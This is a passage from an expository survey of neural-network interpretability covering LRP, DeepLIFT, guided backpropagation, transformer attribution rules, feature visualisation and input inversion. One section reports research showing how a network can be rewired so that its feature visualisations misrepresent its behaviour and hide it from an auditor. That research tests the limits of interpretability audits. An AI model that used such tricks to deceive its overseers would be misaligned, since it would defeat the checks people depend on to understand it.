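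DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, also works layer by layer but compares the input with a reference input, much as Integrated Gradients uses a baseline. The simpler of its two rules for a ReLU replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its total. With the reference (0, 4), the total of h2 in the small network rises from −4 to 3 and its output from 0 to 3, so the ratio is 3/7. The contributions are about (3.71, −1.71), the same as Integrated Gradients gave for that baseline. The two methods always agree in networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs and a linear output, but they can differ in deeper networks.

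### The horses with a source tag

The best-known discovery made with LRP came from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who compared two image classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The network's average precision on horses was 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier's was 80.5%, so the test scores gave no reason to suspect either.

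The heat maps showed relevance on the horse and rider for the neural network, but concentrated in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About one in five of the horse pictures had a source tag, a small copyright mark, in that corner. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade in a widely used benchmark.

They then tested the suspicion by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output stayed virtually the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier's output changed from car to horse. Because the edits changed only the tag, they show directly that the classifier relied on it. The researchers had used the heat map to choose which of thousands of possible edits to try.

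The classifier with the tag was not a neural network, although LRP can handle both. But the neural network had a shortcut of its own. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with a procedure called spectral relevance analysis, which computes heat maps for a whole class of images, shrinks them to a common size and groups the similar ones. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, it produced four groups:

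- maps centred on a horse and rider
- maps centred on hurdles and other riding equipment
- maps centred on a tag in an upright picture
- maps centred on a tag in a wide picture

For the neural network, one group of aeroplane images had its relevance at the borders. The network needed square inputs, so the photographs had been padded, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. People who inspected the heat maps of all 20 classes by eye had missed this.

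The same study applied LRP to networks that played Atari games. In Pinball, the heat maps of a well-trained network did not highlight the flippers. Inspecting its games showed that the network relied on nudging the table instead. It moved the ball through one scoring switch four times, which earned an extra ball, and then kept the ball passing through another switch indefinitely. It never nudged hard enough to trigger the tilt penalty.

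In Breakout, where a player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, Lapuschkin and colleagues measured how much relevance fell on different objects over 200 stages of training. They repeated the training six times and showed every version of the network the same recorded frames. The ball gained relevance first, then the paddle. After roughly 40 stages, the networks began to tunnel through the sides of the wall, and relevance on the tunnels also rose. Gradient maps of the same networks did not respond to the tunnels. In both games, the evidence for what the heat maps meant came from watching the play. Removing the flippers from the screen, for example, would have tested more directly whether the Pinball network used them.

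### Maps that redraw the photograph

Nie and colleagues wanted to explain why guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines of an object but gives almost the same picture for any class. They analysed a network with random weights, made up of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer. Such a network has learned nothing, so an accurate picture of its weights should look like noise.

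For each small patch of the photograph, the forward ReLU keeps the filters that respond positively to it. If we treat the filters and the patch as vectors, these are the filters that point within 90 degrees of the patch. Their components in other directions cancel on average, so adding up enough of them reproduces the patch. In the true gradient, the weights from the class score multiply these filters by positive and negative numbers equally often, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the remaining weights are all positive and each patch reappears. Together the patches form a copy of the photograph, whichever class score the signal came from. Nie and colleagues prove that the copy becomes accurate as the number of filters grows. For filters covering 3 by 3 colour pixels, on the order of 1,000 are enough to bring the estimation error below 0.1.

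The small size of the filters matters because a fully connected network has to reproduce the whole image at once instead of patch by patch. In tests, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters. Deconvolutional networks behave the same way once the network has max-pooling, because the pooling positions indicate which filters responded.

Trained filters respond only to certain patterns, such as edges, so smooth areas drop out and the copy is partial. The picture can then look like an explanation, because the object is outlined and the background is gone. But when Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomised the fully connected ones, the picture hardly changed. They also compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 images, and gradient maps differed far more than those of the two modified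 methods. When they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat, the gradient map changed substantially and the other two did not.

These tests show that a guided backpropagation map reflects which parts of the photograph pass through the convolutional layers. They give no evidence that the map shows why the network preferred one class over another.

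### Rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a similar fault, with a different cause, in LRP's positive-only rule. At (2, 1), this rule gives x1 2/3 of the relevance of h1 and all the relevance of h2. If the hidden units have only positive relevance, x1's share must be between 2/3 and 1, whichever class we are explaining.

Suppose that another layer of two units sits above h1 and h2 and divides its relevance in the same proportions. Its first unit passes 2/3 to h1 and 1/3 to h2, so x1 receives 2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 1 = 7/9 of that unit's relevance. The second unit passes everything to h1, so x1 receives 2/3. The possible range of x1's share has shrunk from 1/3 to 1/9, and one more such layer would shrink it to 1/27. After enough layers, every class produces practically the same map.

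Sixt and colleagues prove the general version. Each layer of the positive-only rule is a matrix of non-negative fractions, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers, including the last one, which determines the class, can then change only the overall scale of the map, and that difference disappears when software adjusts the map's brightness for display.

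They tested this on 200 images with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, the normalised maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. They also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured how similar the directions of the results were, with 1 meaning the same direction. All but two of the methods reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the positive-only rule exceeded 0.999999.

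The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which is gradient times input. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets a negative weight move relevance from one to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT failed too. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also failed. Larger values of α and β can prevent the problem but produce noisy maps, so the negative contributions that make a map specific to a class also seem to make it look messy.

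Combining rules helps only partly. With the basic rule in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and the alpha-beta rule below them, the later layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but could not bring out different details within a region. The combination did not solve the problem in ResNet-50.

This criticism affects Lapuschkin and colleagues' game results more than their source tag finding. Their game networks had five layers with weights, and the heat maps used the positive-only rule in all but the lowest. The maps may therefore show which objects the convolutional layers had learned to detect more than which objects determined the choice between left and right. That would fit their observation that relevance focused on the ball before the network could play well. The source tag finding came from a Fisher vector classifier, whose heat maps used other rules, and editing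 the pictures confirmed it.

Defenders of the modified rules have replied in two ways. Binder and colleagues object that tests which randomise a network's upper layers tend to preserve the scale of the activity, so units with large activations still make large contributions and the maps should look similar. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, doubt that large activations are the cause. When they started the backward pass from a high layer using only the weakest tenth of its active units, the maps looked the same.

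They reply that critics have misunderstood the maps' purpose. They extend the image-copying result of Nie and colleagues to LRP and conclude that a map shows the information the network used but doesn't score each pixel's importance. Random weights leave the copying mechanism intact, which is why randomisation changes the maps so little. When they set most of the weights in the later layers to zero, the maps lost much of their content, so they do depend on those layers to some extent. They also fed maps back into a classifier of small images. When a map alone was enough to reproduce the classifier's original response, the classifier was more likely to have been right about that image.

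Under this reply, the maps are reasonable for showing what survives as a photograph passes through the network. But accepting it means giving up the claim that LRP divides a decision among the inputs, at least for the positive-only rule. Someone who wants to know why the network chose "cat" rather than "dog" still needs a method whose result depends on the class.

### What attention and normalisation break

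LRP's rules assume that each unit adds up weighted inputs, but two components of a transformer do something else. The first is attention, which mixes information between tokens (the words or image patches that the model processes). For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys and uses the softmax function to turn the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is O = A·V, where A holds these weights and V the values. A and V both depend on the input, and LRP's rules for dividing up a sum don't specify how to divide a product between its factors.

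The second is LayerNorm, which subtracts the average from a token's numbers and divides them by their spread. Doubling all the numbers also doubles the spread, so the result stays the same apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant. The contributions from gradient times input therefore add up to zero, however large the layer's output is.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies these two components as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the spread as constants, fixed at their values from this forward pass. Attention then becomes a weighted sum of the values, LayerNorm becomes a linear function, and relevance is conserved again. But because relevance never passes through the attention weights, the explanation doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. If one word matters only because it directs attention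 to another, CP-LRP can miss it.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore send relevance through the attention weights as well. Half the relevance of each product goes to A and half to V. The half that reaches A continues through the softmax by a rule based on a linear approximation:

R_Z,i = Z_i · (R_A,i − A_i · Σ_k R_A,k)

where Z_i is the number that entered the softmax for token i. From there it splits in half again between queries and keys. The whole procedure costs about as much as one backward pass, and Achtibat and colleagues report that it was more faithful than the alternatives on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

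Splitting each product's relevance equally between its two factors makes the results depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with x1·x2·x3 at the values 2, 3 and 4. Computing (x1·x2)·x3 gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing x1·(x2·x3) gives 12, 6 and 6. The output is 24 either way, and setting any one input to zero changes it by 24. You, Zeng and colleagues also trained a simplified attention network on handwritten digits and computed it in two equivalent orders. The two sets of relevances had a correlation of only 0.79.

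You and colleagues also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is hidden. On short film reviews, the average correlation with these scores was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 and 0.25. In another test, which removes words in order of relevance and tracks the model's output, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short reviews and CP-LRP did slightly better on the long ones. Sending relevance through the attention weights addresses an omission, but the softmax approximation seems to introduce errors, particularly in the middle and later layers.

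Later work mostly refines these choices. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that one can implement AttnLRP as gradient times input after modifying the non-linear layers, which makes it easy to add to existing software. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) assigns a share of the relevance to positional encodings, the numbers that represent each token's position, because earlier rules ignored them and so broke conservation. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, returns to fixed attention weights. It records how well each stage conserves relevance and stops if any normalisation layer still uses the unmodified calculation.

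### The backward pass as a two-player game

By 2026 there were so many rules that comparing them had become a problem. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the gradient and the whole alpha-beta family from two closely related games. It builds on a 2025 proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game on its connections.

Play begins at the output and moves back one layer per round. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop, for a payoff of zero, or continue. A sensible player continues only if the unit's total is positive, just as ReLU passes on a total only if it is positive. In the first version, the Stopping Game, play then moves to a random unit in the layer below, chosen with probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. Each move multiplies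 the stakes by the sum of the weight sizes.

In the small network at (2, 1), play goes from the output to h1 or h2 with probability 1/2 each, and the stakes double. From h1 it goes to x1 or x2 with equal probability, and the stakes double again. From h2 it goes to x1 with probability 2/3, or to x2 with probability 1/3 and a change of turn, and the stakes triple. Multiplying each path's probability by its final stakes gives 3 for x1, with 1 coming through h1 and 2 through h2. For x2, the path through h1 gives 1 to the first player and the path through h2 gives 1 to the opponent, so they cancel. The result, (3, 0), is the gradient, and the paper proves that the method gives the gradient for ReLU networks in general.

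In the second version, the Routing Game, the players choose the route themselves and get a bonus for keeping their choices random. At the standard strength of this bonus, called the temperature, the best strategy is to choose each lower unit with probability proportional to its contribution. For the positive-only rule at (2, 1), play reaches x1 with probability 1/2 · 2/3 + 1/2 · 1 = 5/6 and x2 with probability 1/6. Multiplying by the output of 6 gives (5, 1), as before. The settings α and β determine how much positive and negative routes count, and ε adds another way to leave the game.

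The game is useful in practice because changing it produces new attribution rules. Lowering the temperature makes players favour the largest contribution. At half the standard temperature, each contribution counts in proportion to its square, and the small network's attributions are (5.4, 0.6) instead of (5, 1). Players can also be risk-averse and avoid routes that input noise would easily disturb. For transformers, the game holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does.

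The paper tested these variants on photographs with known object outlines, measuring the share of relevance that fell inside the outline. On 565 test images, the best variant for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 scored 0.711, against 0.644 for the best existing methods. The unmodified alpha-beta rule scored 0.509, so the improvement came from the new settings. The paper selected those settings on separate images and tuned the competing methods too. On Pascal VOC 2012, it kept its own settings and retuned the competing methods, and its variant scored higher, at 0.459 to 0.413. The difference was clear on VGG-16, at 0.685 to 0.613, and small on ResNet-50, at 0.719 to 0.711.

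A high localisation score is good evidence about a network only if the network relied on the object. A correct map of the classifier that looked for source tags would place relevance outside the horse and score badly. The paper therefore also removed the most relevant pixels first and measured how quickly the class score fell, where a lower number is better. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP did best, with 6.43 over the first 20% of pixels, while the variant with the best localisation scored 7.48. A variant chosen for this test scored 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP. The paper acknowledges that sharper routing can remove evidence outside the object that the network did use.

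## Searching for the input a unit responds to most strongly

A heat map explains one score for one photograph. To find what a unit responds to in general, we can search for an image that activates it as strongly as possible. This search is called activation maximisation, and Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009. The image it produces is called a feature visualisation.

### The search step by step

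The class images of Simonyan and colleagues came from a search of this kind, in which the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The search usually starts from random noise. Each pixel moves a small step along the gradient of the unit's activity, and the procedure repeats with the new image. In symbols, one step is

x ← x + η · ∂s(x)/∂x

where s(x) is the unit's activity for image x and η is the step size. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, this climbs to a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

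Most versions also subtract a penalty for implausible images. This penalty R, the regulariser, has a weight λ, and the search then tries to maximise

s(x) − λ · R(x)

In the small network, a penalty of half the squared length of the input puts the maximum at (3, 0), as before. If the search starts at (0.2, 0.1), where both hidden units are on, the gradient of the penalised score is (3 − x1, −x2) = (2.8, −0.1). With η = 0.5, the first step leads to (1.6, 0.05), the second to (2.3, 0.025), and later steps approach the maximum. A search that starts at (−1, −1) fails because both hidden units are off there, so the gradient of f is zero and the penalty shrinks the input towards (0, 0).

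The search can also target a group of units. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly maximised a whole feature map. To visualise classes, they got better images by maximising the raw class score than by maximising the probability, possibly because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also altered photographs to maximise the response of an entire layer. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each pass made it more birdlike, which strengthened the layer's response on the next pass. Google released this program as DeepDream. Maximising lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while maximising higher layers filled the sky with animals, because the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals. DeepDream gives some idea of which patterns a layer can detect, but it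 is a poor guide to what the original photograph shows, since the feedback turns faint resemblances into detailed objects.

### Why the raw result looks like noise

Without a regulariser, the search usually produces fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit. Olah and colleagues connect this noise with adversarial examples, such as imperceptibly altered images of a dog and a cat that a network labelled "airliner". An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in a unit's activity.

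The network's design also contributes to the noise. Many convolutional layers move their kernel two pixels at a time. If the kernel is three pixels wide, neighbouring placements overlap by one pixel, so every second pixel feeds two results and the pixels in between feed only one. The backward signal tends to be stronger at the pixels that feed two, and repeated steps create a checkerboard pattern in the image. Max-pooling also makes the signal uneven by passing it to only one position in each patch. Olah and colleagues do not consider the noise fully explained.

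We can penalise the noise directly with a total variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, although a filter that blurs only the areas between edges weakens them less.

Random shifts reduce the noise because it depends on exact pixel positions. If the program moves the image slightly before each step, a pattern keeps gaining strength only if it still excites the unit after moving a few pixels. An eye or a wheel can do that more easily than a checkerboard. Over 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

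Olah and colleagues also changed which numbers the search adjusts. An image can be written as a sum of waves, called its Fourier components, from broad ones that carry large shapes to fine ones that carry detail. In photographs, the broad waves carry most of the energy. The researchers rescaled the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, and let the search adjust them instead of the pixels. A step of a given size then changes large shapes more than fine detail. This does not move the maxima, but it can change which one the search reaches. The researchers could not tell whether it merely speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser.

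A later method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at its typical value in photographs and adjusts only its phase (where its crests fall). *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies MACO to the units that contributed to a particular prediction, so the picture relates to that decision.

The most realistic pictures come from image generators trained on photographs. The search adjusts the generator's input, so every candidate image resembles a photograph. Some papers still use the simpler penalties. *SALVE* (2025), for example, combines a penalty on large pixel values with total variation and random transformations.

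### What the regulariser adds to the picture

Suppose that x1 and x2 in the small network are neighbouring pixels. If we also subtract half the squared difference between them, the best input moves from (3, 0) to (2, 1). Around that point, f equals 3·x1, so x2 has no effect on it. The 1 comes entirely from the penalty, which is smaller when neighbouring pixels have similar values. Someone who saw only the resulting input might wrongly conclude that the network responds to x2.

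*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in terms of probability. Maximising s(x) − λ·R(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λ·R(x)). The factor exp(−λ·R(x)) acts as a prior, an assumption about which images are plausible before the unit's response is taken into account. If R is total variation, for instance, the prior makes smooth images more probable, so the resulting image reflects both this assumption and what the unit responds to.

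To judge whether a feature came from the network or the regulariser, we can ask whether the regulariser could have supplied it. For the dumbbell images, Mordvintsev and colleagues required statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. That constraint contains no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the network, which had learned to associate them with dumbbells. This inference would fail with a learned generator, which could add the arms itself if it had been trained on images of lifters holding dumbbells.

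The method is most useful in cases like this, where it revealed the arms without anyone having to suspect them beforehand. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports a similar association for the class "pineapple". When visualised, the three internal units most relevant to the class seemed to detect groups of fruit, which appear in many of the training pictures.

### Can people predict a unit's behaviour from its picture?

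Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's activity from things that accompany them. Photographs of dogs may not reveal whether a unit responds to eyes or to whole faces, because the two usually occur together, but an optimised image might contain only eyes. If they are right, people who see the optimised images should better predict how the unit will respond.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on Inception V1, the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. On each trial, participants saw nine reference images that excited a feature map strongly and nine that excited it very little. They chose which of two new photographs would excite it more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

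Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. Participants also answered faster and more confidently with photographs. Without references, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% of the time with photographs. When participants saw only one reference image, they chose correctly about 73% of the time with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image. Experts on such networks did no better than lay people.

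Photographs may have an unfair advantage as explanations when the test questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should help people understand how the network handles natural images. They also say they made the task as easy as they could by drawing the two test photographs from opposite extremes of the feature map's range. The 82% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to typical performance.

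A second experiment tested the claim about causes more directly. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit and covered part of each with a square patch. They placed the patch where it reduced the unit's activity most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's eyes, for example, should pick the copy with the eyes still visible.

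Of the 323 crowd workers in the experiment, those who saw feature visualisations were right about 67% of the time, and those who saw photographs or other kinds of reference image did equally well, at 66% to 67%. People with no reference images still reached 60%. Picking the copy in which the main object stays visible scored 63%, as did picking the one whose patch hides less contrast. The two lead researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only slightly better than the crowd. Feature visualisations did help, but they showed no advantage over photographs in a task designed to reveal one. However, a fixed square is a crude way to remove a feature, and more precise edits might give a different result.

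Both experiments used a network from 2014. Larger networks might have clearer units, since they have more units to represent features separately. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and their training sets from about one million images to 400 million. Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more images. Participants were about 80% accurate when the example images were photographs, and in every network they were less accurate when the examples were synthetic.

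Synthetic images were significantly more helpful for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for the ordinary version. This fits the explanation of the noise, because the search should find fewer meaningless patterns to exploit in such a network. Photographs were still more useful than synthetic images, even for the resistant version.

For two networks, the same study then made the task slightly harder by drawing test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activity instead of the very top. People's accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Seeing what excites a unit most therefore helped people very little in recognizing what excites it fairly strongly, and most photographs that a network processes activate the unit much less than the most extreme ones.

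### Pictures unrelated to normal behaviour

The pictures in all these experiments came from ordinary networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed two ways to build a network whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with how it handles photographs.

Their first method uses the fact that the search begins with noise and ends with a synthetic image, so it never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from the search. They then combined it with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. In effect, the new unit computes

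A = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − k·E)

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the second term is zero and A equals F. During the search, E is 0, so the first term is zero and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues rewired the whole last layer of Inception V1 in this way, and could make the units' feature visualisations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier, E, occasionally made a mistake. The second method needs no classifier. Feature visualisations usually excite units far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay silent until activation exceeds the level photographs produce, then take over. In ResNet-50, this made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical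 and left the accuracy unchanged.

A company could use such a trick to hide something from an auditor, and Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on feature visualisations to audit a model that someone else has trained. For ordinary networks, the trick is only a reason to suspect that visualisations and photographs might produce the same output through different computations.

To test the suspicion, they generated pictures for the classes of an unmodified Inception V1 and compared the activity these pictures caused in each layer with the activity photographs caused. On their scale, 1 means a picture resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a picture made for "cat" resembled photographs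 of cats little more than a photograph of a pizza did, and it rose only in the last third.

Some difference is harmless, since a picture with unusual colours or textures might still contain the right parts. But the mismatch extended to middle layers that are supposed to detect such parts. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. They tested class pictures from one method in one network, so the result may not hold for other methods.

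### What a maximum can tell us

Even a perfect search would find only the inputs that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, from which we can infer little about its responses to other inputs. Suppose we know that a unit computes a weighted sum of two inputs between 0 and 1. Both 0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2 and 0.1·x1 + 0.9·x2 have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1), so perfect visualisations of the two units would be identical. Yet for the input (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1.

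Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. Someone who knows which inputs produce a unit's minimum and maximum, and what those two values are, can always guess the value halfway between them and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee the right answer to whether a new input will give a value closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Knowing that the network was trained in the ordinary way, or that its output never falls when an input rises, does not help. Such guarantees are possible only under very strong assumptions, for example that the function is constant or is a linear function of a single input. If we know that the output changes slowly enough with the input, we can at least tell which extreme is closer.

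These theorems describe the worst case. They rule out certainty based on the picture alone, but the pictures of a typical network may still be informative. Borowski and colleagues' participants scored well above chance using such pictures. But their accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, as one would expect if maxima reveal little about the values below them.

### Pictures as hypotheses to check

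Defenders of feature visualisation can accept much of this criticism. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They used the pictures to form guesses, then checked those guesses against photographs.

For one unit, the search produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The researchers then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs that strongly activated the unit supported this guess, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur. The first image alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. A single image is even less adequate for a unit with several triggers, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and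 cars. However, Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that weak tools made such mixtures look more arbitrary than they are.

Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside photographs. But showing people both kinds of image adds little by itself. In the occlusion experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants who saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than those who saw only one kind. The benefit in the dog-fur case came from making a prediction that photographs could contradict.

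Neuroscientists can test a model's predictions about which images excite a living brain. They fit a network-based model to recorded brain activity, search for an image that excites part of the model, and show it to the subject. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that earlier researchers had used this method to drive neurons in a macaque's visual cortex, and extends it to people using brain scans. A strong response confirms that the image excites the target, but doesn't show which part of the image caused the response.

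### Staying closer to real photographs

Recent methods mostly try to keep the search away from images that no camera would produce. Görgün and colleagues look for an image that produces the same distribution of activity in several layers as real reference photographs do, rather than one that maximises a unit's activity. This penalises repetitive patterns, which cause more strong responses than a photograph would. For internal units, the method weights the activity by its relevance to the unit, computed with LRP. The weighting is meant to leave out things such as the grass behind an animal.

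VITAL's pictures were much easier to recognise than those from earlier methods. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, compared with 29% of MACO's and 21% of those from the older Fourier method, even though those two methods had also maximised that class's score. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognised 67% of VITAL's pictures for ResNet-50, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people who were given no class name also described VITAL's pictures more accurately than those from the other methods.

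Görgün and colleagues object to learned generators because it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the generator. It may also be unclear which parts come from their own reference photographs. If every reference photograph of a dumbbell included an arm, matching the photographs' statistics could put an arm into the picture even if the class score did not depend on it. The relevance weighting should reduce this problem, but only as far as the LRP scores are correct.

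Zhou and colleagues choose a prior openly and draw many images instead of looking for a single best one. They sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p is the distribution of natural images, as approximated by a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. The number β controls how strongly the unit's activity influences the result. At β = 0 the samples are ordinary images, and as β grows they shift towards images that excite the unit. Among all distributions with the same average activity, this one stays closest to natural images, in the sense of having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from them.

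Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, comparing it with competing methods at similar activity levels. Four people rated sets of images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a shared concept, without knowing which method had produced them. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Two AI models gave similar ratings. The raters also wrote down what they thought each feature meant, and their descriptions agreed more closely for the new method. This agreement is weaker evidence than the prediction tasks, because raters can agree on a description that does not predict the feature's activity on new photographs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural-looking images may hide unnatural-looking evidence that the model uses. This could include the patterns behind adversarial examples, which a search without a regulariser finds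 easily.

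## Reconstructing an input from the network's internal activity

Inversion starts from activity that a real input produced, whereas feature visualisation shows what would excite a unit, whether or not any real input does. A researcher runs a photograph or a prompt through the network, records the activity of one layer, and tries to work out the input from that record. If the reconstruction shows a red apple on the left, the layer has probably kept the apple's colour and position, unless the reconstruction method supplied them.

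### Searching for an image that matches

Mahendran and Vedaldi treated inversion as a search. Let Φ(x) be the layer's activity for an image x, and Φ₀ the recorded activity. They looked for the image that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁·R₁(x) + λ₂·R₂(x)

The fraction measures how far the network's activity for the image is from the recorded activity. R₁ and R₂ are penalties that favour images that look like photographs. R₁ grows steeply when pixel values leave their normal range, and R₂ is a variant of total variation. The search starts from random noise and proceeds as in activation maximisation.

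*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) reconstructed 100 photographs from the activity they produced at each stage of an image classifier. Reconstructions from the earliest stages nearly matched the originals, and those from later convolutional layers were faithful but increasingly fuzzy. The fully connected layers produced similar parts in a different arrangement. From the deepest layers, a photograph of a flamingo came back as several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes.

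The last layer's activity was the easiest to match, with an average error of 8.5%, although the pictures reconstructed from it looked least like the photographs. The error measures differences in activity, not pixels, and a layer with only 1,000 numbers puts few constraints on an image. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, the match remained very accurate, but the pictures barely resembled natural images.

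In the small network, for example, every input on a half-line produces the hidden values (4, 0). A search with a slight penalty on the input's squared length returns the shortest of these inputs, about (1.33, 2.67), whichever one was the real input.

### Training a second network to undo the first

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder, a separate network that takes a layer's activity and outputs an image. Training minimises the squared difference between that image and the original photograph. The best possible output under this measure is the average of all natural images that could have produced the activity, weighted by how likely each one is. Blur in the reconstruction therefore indicates which details the activity does not determine.

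Given that average as input, the network may not produce the same activity, just as the midpoint of two inputs that score 6 in the small network may score 3. A search looks for an input that reproduces the activity, and any further resemblance to the original depends on the search's penalties. A decoder is trained to produce pictures that are close to the original on average, but nothing requires those pictures to reproduce the activity.

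Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one decoder for each layer of AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs. The error roughly doubled at the first fully connected layer, but a decoder could still recover colours and the rough positions of objects from just the 1,000 final class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead searched for an image that produced matching activity. Their pictures from comparable layers were sharper but did not preserve the colours or positions. A search that fails to recover a colour is therefore poor evidence that the layer holds no information about it.

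A decoder can also add details that the activity doesn't contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained other decoders on older, hand-designed image descriptors computed from greyscale pictures. These decoders had learned which colours usually go with which shapes, so they often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly but sometimes produced the wrong colour.

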